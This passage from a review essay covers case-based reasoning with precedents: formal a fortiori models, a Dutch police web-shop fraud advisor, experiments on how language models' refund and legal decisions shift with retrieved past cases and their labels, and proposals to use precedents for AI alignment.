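Van Woerkom calls a precedent citable if it has the same outcome as the new case and the new case is at least as strong on one feature or more. This is a weak condition, so the definition of the best citable precedent matters more. Prakken and Ratsma's definition compares sets of differences that include the precedents' values. The table applies it to the 50-year-old with five offences and three men with high ratings:

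| Precedent | New case is weaker on | Identical features | Best, original definition | Best, van Woerkom's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 years, 4 offences | age | sex | yes | no |
| 40 years, 7 offences | age, offences | sex | yes | no |
| 50 years, 6 offences | offences | age, sex | yes | yes |

The man in the second row differs on both features, but he still counts as a best precedent under the original definition because his age and number of offences are not the same as the others'. Van Woerkom instead counts the features on which the new case is weaker, chooses the precedents with the fewest, and breaks ties by the number of identical features. On the three datasets, this reduced the average number of best precedents to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6. He considers this definition somewhat ad hoc.

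The most similar precedent is not necessarily the easiest to defend. If the proponent cites the man with six offences, the opponent will object that the new man has only five. The new man is not stronger on any feature, so the proponent can only reply that one offence makes no difference.

Prakken and Ratsma leave open what may compensate for what, and their experiments allowed every compensation. Van Woerkom considers three requirements:

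- If some strengths compensate for a weakness, they still do so when the new case has further strengths.
- Whatever compensates for several weaknesses also compensates for any part of them.
- If one set of strengths compensates for one weakness and another set for another, the two sets together compensate for both.

The last requirement seems too generous because it lets the same strength count twice. If a fifth offence makes up for five more years of age, and also for being a woman, it would have to make up for both at once.

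Another difficulty is that the definition of compensation depends only on the values in the new case. If five offences can compensate for being 50, they do so whether the man in the precedent was 45 or 20. *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines justification as a relation between whole cases. A precedent that forces an outcome always justifies it, but a precedent can also justify an outcome it does not force. For example, a high rating for a 25-year-old man with four offences does not force one for a 30-year-old with five, but it can justify one if the extra offence outweighs the five-year difference in age.

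In his thesis, van Woerkom proves that the proponent wins exactly when the cited precedent justifies the prediction, so the dialogue is not strictly necessary. But someone still has to decide which precedents justify which outcomes, which brings back the weights that the result model was designed to avoid. Van Woerkom and his colleagues list how to find such relations automatically as an open question.

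### Contradictory or missing training data

If the training data are inconsistent, both sides may be able to cite a precedent that forces their outcome. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, give each precedent a score for its authority. One version of the score is the share of cases at least as strong for the precedent's outcome as the precedent that actually had that outcome. If three did and one did not, the score is 0.75. Their preferred version also depends on how many cases support the precedent.

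Choosing precedents by authority as well as similarity almost eliminated conflicts between forced outcomes. In a sample of 6,000 COMPAS records, the number of conflicts fell from 492,176 to none. The data are as inconsistent as before, but the user no longer sees this. Because the classifier is less accurate on inconsistent cases, it would be better to show the user the conflict as well as the most authoritative precedent.

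When the training data are secret, private or lost, Peters and colleagues instead use the program's own earlier predictions as precedents. On the telephone data, this gave about as many best precedents as the original labels did. The predictions reflect what the program learned, but the method may justify one mistake by citing another. The researchers say users should always know which kind of precedent they are seeing.

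### Classifying web shops at the Dutch police

The Dutch police use the result model to give advice, without a separate classifier. They receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud each year, many about web shops that did not deliver. Some of these shops are fraudulent, and others just have delivery problems. Police analysts check the suspicious ones. The police have fraudulent shops taken offline and may put trustworthy ones on a list they use when handling later complaints. No legal rule defines a fraudulent shop, so analysts rely on their experience with earlier ones.

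Odekerken and Bex (2020), in *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop*, first described the system, which works in four steps:

1. A program downloads the shop's pages and extracts features from them, such as a trustmark logo.
2. Rules turn the features into factors. For example, if the logo is present but the trustmark company has no record of the shop, the shop is using a fake logo.
3. The system compares the factors with those of earlier shops and gives its advice: trustworthy, fraudulent or undecided.
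4. The analyst checks the advice, corrects any errors and makes the decision.

In a sample explanation, a shop seems trustworthy because its company registration and VAT numbers are valid, as they were for an earlier trustworthy shop. The explanation also suggests making a payment to see where the money goes, since the advice would change if it went to a foreign bank account. Odekerken and Bex include such suggestions partly because analysts might otherwise rely too much on the system and miss its mistakes.

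### Deciding which missing fact to look for

Some facts about a shop are easy to obtain, such as the number of complaints. Others take work, and an automatic search may miss something. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, therefore give each feature of a new shop a set of possible values. The shop's status is stable if the precedents give the same result whichever of these values turn out to be true. Their example has three precedents:

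| Shop | Trustmark | Terms and conditions page | Fake payment option | Complaints | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 10 | trustworthy |
| 2 | no | no | yes | 5 | fraudulent |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | 2 | fraudulent |

A trustmark and a terms page count in a shop's favour, while a fake payment option and complaints count against it. A new shop has no trustmark and six complaints. The search found no terms page but may have missed one, and nobody has tested the payment options.

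If the new shop has a fake payment option, Shop 3 forces the conclusion that the new shop is fraudulent. If it has none, no precedent applies and the case is undecided. A terms page would change neither result. The analyst should therefore test the payment options, after which the case's status is stable and there is no need to look for a terms page.

Odekerken and colleagues call a possible value relevant to an outcome if ruling it out is part of some minimal way of making that outcome stable. "Minimal" means that nothing is ruled out unnecessarily. Ruling out a working payment option is relevant to the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent, but ruling out a terms page is not. They prove that an analyst who keeps ruling out relevant values will reach a stable result, as long as the outcome remains possible. The definition does not account for cost, so an analyst cannot use it to choose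 between a phone call and a test purchase if either could settle the case.

Checking every combination of values would take too long, since six features with six possible values each give 46,656 combinations. But if every feature has one best and one worst possible value, the system needs to check only the most favourable and the least favourable combinations, much as in van Woerkom's treatment of unknown factors. If the precedents give the same result for both, the status is stable. When a feature has several best or worst values because some of them cannot be ranked, the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

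The analyst can add each decision to the record. An analyst who disagrees with a forced outcome can keep the record consistent by leaving the new decision out, removing the precedents that conflict with it, or correcting the facts recorded for the precedents or the new shop. The record's consistency is therefore not evidence that the decisions were good.

### When no precedent settles a case

The police system leaves undecided shops to the analyst, whose decisions may then settle later cases.

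Canavotto and Horty have proposed that machines could acquire norms in a similar way. People would decide cases as they arise and give their reasons, rather than write complete rules in advance, and the machine would have to follow the resulting rankings. For example, a household robot might ask a parent whether a child who tidied her room but was rude to her teacher may have ice cream. The answer would guide it in similar cases. Several people could contribute decisions, provided that each new one is consistent with those before it. But someone would still have to list the factors and specify which outcome each one favors, and the first people to decide would constrain everyone after them.

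A program could instead decide an open case by following the most similar precedent. This can break the a fortiori rule. Suppose one judge released a defendant in {T, P}, who had community ties and a conviction, and another detained a defendant in {A, P, V}, who had perfect attendance, a conviction and a second charge. The program measures similarity by counting the factors on which two cases differ:

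| New case | Differences from {T, P}, released | Differences from {A, P, V}, detained | Program's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| {T, P, V} | 1 | 2 | release |
| {T, A, P, V} | 2 | 1 | detention |

Both cases are open under the result model, but the program detains the defendant with the better record. If it added each decision to the case base and then followed the constraint, the contradiction would disappear, but the outcome for both defendants would depend on whose case was decided first.

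A Utrecht master's thesis, *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, tested this combination on the Dutch driving licence authority's decisions about whether people with health problems were fit to drive. The a fortiori rule alone left a significant number of cases undecided. The combined method did no better than similarity alone, and its decisions were less like those of the human decision-makers. If it used similarity only for the cases the rule left undecided, the difference must have come from the cases the rule decided. That would suggest that the authority's decisions did not always follow the rule, or that the chosen features or their directions were wrong.

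### Faithfulness and use

Prakken and Ratsma state that their method does not explain how a program reached its prediction. The justification depends only on the training data, the new case and the prediction, so two programs that make the same prediction for different reasons receive the same justification. In the recidivism example, the program might have given the man a high rating mainly because he is a man, but the dialogue would mention only his age and offences, since the cited precedents are also men. Using the program's own predictions as precedents brings the justification closer to how the program behaves, but does not show which features caused a particular prediction.

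The police system bases its advice on the comparison it shows the analyst, so its explanation is faithful to that step. Errors can still occur earlier, when the system extracts the features.

There is little evidence on whether these methods improve human decisions. Prakken and Ratsma call for tests with users, as do Peters and colleagues, but neither team reports any. Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, describes the web shop system built for the police but gives no figures for its accuracy or its effect on analysts. She reports results for a related system that helps citizens file fraud complaints. People have used it more than 300,000 times, its advice agrees with the analysts' decisions in about 85 per cent of the submitted complaints, and users gave it 4.3 out of 5 on average. But that system applies legal rules instead of comparing precedents, so these results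 do not apply to the web shop system. A direct test of the web shop system would give analysts some advice known to be wrong and measure whether they notice the errors more often when the system also names a fact worth checking.

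## Language models that decide with past cases

The Dutch police system compares web shops by a fixed rule and leaves the decision to an analyst. Many newer tools instead retrieve a few similar past cases and give them to a language model along with the written policy. The model then decides, and no rule specifies how much the past cases should count.

### Labels and facts in refund requests

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed either the facts of a past case or its recorded decision, which they call its label, and measured the effect on the LLM's decisions.

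The requests concerned refunds, warranties and claims under nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, Apple and eBay. The researchers paraphrased each policy as five or six criteria. They kept 65 borderline requests from 310 candidates. Their main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had approved these in 25 to 75 per cent of trial decisions. For each of the 65, they wrote three near-copies whose facts called for approval and three whose facts called for denial.

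In one request, an Airbnb guest asks for a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six decisions. The researchers then showed it three near-copies of the request that warranted denial, such as one in which the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour. DeepSeek never approved the refund when these cases were labeled DENY, and always approved it when the same cases were labeled APPROVE.

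The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate over all 65 requests. Without past cases, the rate was 51.5 per cent.

| Facts of the three past cases | Labelled APPROVE | No label | Labelled DENY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for denial | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |
| Call for approval | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |

Changing the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 44.6 points in the first row and 33.6 in the second. The average, 39.1 points, is the label effect. Without labels, DeepSeek approved a request about 24 points less often next to cases whose facts called for approval than next to cases whose facts called for denial. Yao and colleagues call this difference the facts contrast.

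Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the outcome reduced the label effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Directly instructing it not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only to 29.1. In another test, on invented policies, the effect was 55.1 points when DeepSeek answered immediately and 37.5 when it reasoned in writing first.

Six Claude and GPT models then decided the same requests. Many of the original near-copies that called for approval did so under a different criterion from the one that made the request borderline, so the researchers wrote a second set of near-copies that changed only the facts relevant to the latter criterion. The table gives the effects in percentage points. Brackets mark effects too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

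| Model | Label effect, original set | Label effect, second set | Facts contrast, original set | Facts contrast, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
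| GPT-6.1 Terra | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The labels had no detectable positive effect on the largest models, Opus and Sol, and with the second set, Sol's decisions moved slightly away from the labels. But all six Claude and GPT models approved a case 13 to 41 points less often when it appeared next to cases that called for approval.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the facts contrast. A model may use the stronger cases to work out what the request lacks, even if the policy doesn't require it. Or the stronger cases may make the request look worse by comparison. The experiment could not separate the two.

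### Do the models reason a fortiori?

Yao and colleagues mention models of precedential constraint only as related work, but their table for DeepSeek can be compared with the result model. Suppose that each borderline request is stronger than the near-copies that call for denial and weaker than those that call for approval. The four labelled combinations then have these consequences:

| Past cases | Label | Result model | DeepSeek's approvals |
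|---|---|---|---|
| weaker than the request | APPROVE | approval forced | 76.7% |
| stronger than the request | DENY | denial forced | 6.4% |
| stronger than the request | APPROVE | open | 40.0% |
| weaker than the request | DENY | open | 32.1% |

DeepSeek's approval rate was highest where the model of precedential constraint forces approval and lowest where it forces denial. A fortiori reasoning would produce this order, but so would two simpler tendencies, copying the label and judging the request by contrast with the cases next to it. Both tendencies favour the forced outcome in the two forced combinations, and they oppose each other in the other two.

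Other results fit the two habits better than they fit the result model. Under that model, cases without labels do not constrain a decision, yet they changed DeepSeek's decisions. The two combinations that leave the decision open should have kept approval near 51.5 per cent, but both lowered it. Denying a weak request is no reason to deny a stronger one, so label copying probably caused the fall to 32.1 per cent.

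The assumption about strength also fails for some of the original near-copies. In the hot-water example, one near-copy that called for approval was a stay that the host cancelled the day before check-in. A cancelled stay is a different ground for a refund, not a worse case of poor hot water. If Airbnb had refused that refund, the guest with poor hot water could still point to a factor that the earlier case lacked. The second set of near-copies avoids most of this problem, and DeepSeek's label effect was larger with that set.

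More importantly, the researchers told the models to apply the written criteria to the facts. Both forced combinations contain labels that contradict those criteria, with APPROVE on a case that calls for denial, or the reverse. A court bound by these decisions would have to follow them, but an employee with a written policy should probably treat them as mistakes, so Opus and Sol cannot be faulted for resisting the labels. Their facts contrast is harder to defend, because the criteria and the request were the same whichever cases appeared next to them.

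Correctly labelled cases, by contrast, would leave every borderline request open under the result model, because a clear approval and a clear denial do not determine the outcome of requests that fall between them. These cases still affected the language models' decisions. In a further test, a keyword search chose three cases for each request from a store of all 780 near-copies. Three annotators had judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. With correctly labelled cases, Opus agreed with the annotators 19.7 points less often than with no cases, and Sol 15.4 points less often. The policy did not directly settle most of these requests, so the annotators' verdicts are also judgements on close calls.

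When the researchers reversed every label in the store, DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points towards the wrong labels. The shift was still 15.6 points after they removed each request's near-copies from the store. They detected no such shift for Opus or Sol.

In a separate test, each request appeared with the near-copies of another request under the same policy. DeepSeek's label effect fell from 39.6 to 6.3 points and was no longer detectable. The size of the problem in a real office therefore depends on how closely its past cases resemble the new ones. Yao and colleagues had no real records to test this on, and they chose requests that were borderline for DeepSeek but may not have been for the other models.

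### A legal precedent

Refund records contain outcomes without reasons, whereas *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) studied precedents that state a rule. Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that an earlier experiment had put to 31 US federal judges. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help at the crimes. Half of the trials included a real precedent that required this proof, which favoured reversing the conviction, and half included one that rejected that requirement. The researchers also varied whether the defendant was remorseful or mocked the court, which was legally irrelevant.

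GPT-4o decided the case 100 times. When the precedent supported the conviction, the model upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 decisions. It upheld the conviction 22 percentage points less often when the precedent supported reversal, or in about three of every four decisions. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges, by contrast, had favoured the remorseful defendant, and precedent had no significant effect on their decisions.

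Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly, and a check with other language models largely confirmed their results. The conclusion seems too generous for the cases where precedent favoured reversal, since the researchers themselves suspect a bias towards upholding the lower court. The precedent was also only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully depart from it, and GPT-4o read a summary because the full text was too long.

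When the researchers told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that the model should consider it too, the defendant's character still had no effect, and the precedent no longer had one either.

### Comparing cases by their factors

A more direct test gives a language model the lists of factors and asks it to compare them. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, did this with CATO's trade secret factors and its hierarchy. A program generated pairs of cases with four factors each and computed the right answers. The models had three tasks, with 253 problems in each:

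1. List every distinction between the new case and the precedent.
2. Analyse one distinction, using the hierarchy.
3. List every significant distinction.

A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent cannot downplay it. In the paper's example, a company that took no security measures lost a trade secret case against a former employee. A second company also took no security measures and had waived confidentiality, but its employee knew the information was confidential. This knowledge is a distinction in the second company's favour. The company's lawyer can emphasise it because nothing in the first case showed that the employee had notice of confidentiality. The opponent cannot downplay it because no other factor in either case supports the same point.

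The first task is the comparison that the result model relies on, and all six language models solved every problem in it. The other two were harder:

| Model | Analyse one distinction | List all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 11.5% |
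| Qwen3, without reasoning | 30.0% | 0.0% |

In the last column, one missing or extra factor makes the whole answer wrong, but this strict scoring explains only part of the drop. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 judged each one correctly 92 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right in about half of the problems. It answered fewer than a quarter of the problems correctly. In one problem, gpt-oss-120b called a distinction significant because it had overlooked a link in the hierarchy through which another factor supported the same issue.

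Zhang and colleagues also report that the models consistently wrote longer reasoning for wrong answers than for right ones. In the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (word fragments) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception and wrote slightly shorter reasoning for its wrong answers in both harder tasks. Longer reasoning may also just mean that the problem was harder. The models date from 2025 and are older than those in the refund study, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

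The tests supplied the factors, but a real tool has to find them in a text. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* examines whether language models represent them internally. The researchers had a model write nearly 8,000 short passages, most of them containing one of CATO's 26 factors. They then trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from the internal activations of three small open models. These classifiers were almost perfect for every factor, but a classifier that used only words and word pairs did about as well, so the activations may reflect typical vocabulary more than legal meaning. In the smallest model, the same internal feature was the best single signal both for the factor that someone could reverse-engineer a product and for CATO's separate factor that the defendant had done so. The study does not test whether the models use such signals to make decisions.

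### Past cases without listed factors

Even if a language model can find factors, an office may not want to list them for thousands of old files. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues propose a system that lists factors only for the new case. Each past case remains a written description with its own language-model agent. The agent decides whether the new case's factors cover everything in the past case's description and, if so, reports which of those factors the past case contains. AA-CBR, which treats past cases as exceptions to a default, then decides the outcome by its usual rules. Agents for irrelevant cases return nothing, which also keeps the contents of those cases private.

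The researchers tested the system on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors. Each test had ten past applications and one new application with six to ten factors. They compared the system with a single prompt that contained all the cases. The table gives the results for GPT-4o. The first figure in each pair is for tests where the default was rejection, and the second is for tests where it was approval.

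| Factors in the new application | Share of past cases that are relevant | Single prompt | Agents with AA-CBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 54%, 60% | 24%, 46% |
| 8 | 25% | 46%, 62% | 74%, 66% |
| 10 | 100% | 18%, 80% | 98%, 96% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. The second column suggests a simpler explanation for much of the improvement. The agents tended to call irrelevant past cases relevant. With six factors, fewer than one of the ten past cases is relevant on average, so this mistake is very damaging. With ten factors, the new application has every possible factor, so all past cases are relevant and the mistake is impossible.

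The measure of success also favours the new system, because an answer counted as correct if it matched AA-CBR, which ignores whether a factor is for or against the applicant. The researchers assigned most past outcomes without regard to the applicants' merits. With a single prompt, the models sometimes counted the factors for and against the applicant, even when told not to. The researchers treated this as an error, but a bank might prefer it to rejecting someone for having a sufficient income.

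It still makes sense for a language model only to extract the factors and for a program to compare the cases, because people can then check each step separately. They cannot do this when a single prompt produces the decision.

### Precedents for aligning AI

Some researchers want to use past cases to bring AI systems' decisions closer to what people want, because written rules leave much open to interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that changing the interpretive strategy can substantially change a model's behaviour even when the rule and situation stay the same.

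*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes an early proposal that first appeared in 2023. For each new decision, a program retrieves similar past cases. A person or a language model selects those that should count as precedents, and the program derives the decision from the selected cases.

Chen and Zhang compared this method with written guidelines in five groups. Three were Reddit communities deciding whether to remove comments, and two were groups of people rating how toxic posts were. In four groups, precedents made people's decisions 16.0 to 23.3 points more accurate than guidelines did, and language models' decisions 20.8 to 32.9 points more accurate. In the fifth, a Reddit community with unusually lenient moderation, the improvement was not significant.

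The gains depended on making the precedents binding. In the four groups that had benefited, people who saw the same past cases but decided freely were not significantly more accurate than with guidelines. The lenient community was again an exception, and free decisions with past cases were 20 points more accurate there than decisions with guidelines. Chen and Zhang tested the free version only on people, because the language models available to them could not process all the cases at once.

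"Accurate" here means agreeing with the group's own earlier decisions or ratings, which also supplied the precedents. The method therefore reproduces a group's standards, including any mistakes. The precedents constrain decisions less than they would in the result model, although Chen and Zhang call them binding. Whoever selects the precedents judges their similarity case by case, so two people can choose different ones and reach opposite decisions.

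*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares such methods with theories of how judges should decide cases. Constitutional AI, in which a model evaluates its answers against written principles, resembles Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret the law in light of moral principles. Case-based methods resemble Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning by analogy. Sunstein observed that people can often agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on the reason for it.

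Caputo discusses a plan by University of Washington researchers, with whom he has since begun to work, to build a repository of cases that would guide a model's behaviour. Experts look at a case, such as a request for legal advice about a mobile game, and name the features that matter, such as the users' ages. A language model writes variants of the case with different ages, and members of the public judge the answers an AI might give to each. When Caputo first wrote about the plan in 2024, the researchers had not yet used it to train a model.

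He objects that the plan lets experts decide in advance which similarities count and gives no way to predict how a model will extend the cases to new situations. He proposes that members of the public choose principles, such as fairness, and then decide generated cases that test what those principles mean. If people who chose different principles agree on a case, it becomes a fixed point for the model.

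This would make the process more democratic, but it does not fully solve the problem of prediction. Suppose people decide that a game must restrict purchases by 15-year-olds, and everyone accepts that being younger can only strengthen the case for restrictions. Under the result model, the decision then also covers 12-year-olds, if nothing else differs in the game's favour. Predicting decisions this way requires a list of relevant features and agreement on which side each one favours, which is close to what Caputo wants to stop experts from supplying. The public could supply it instead, but people who agree on outcomes for different reasons may also disagree about which side a feature favours.
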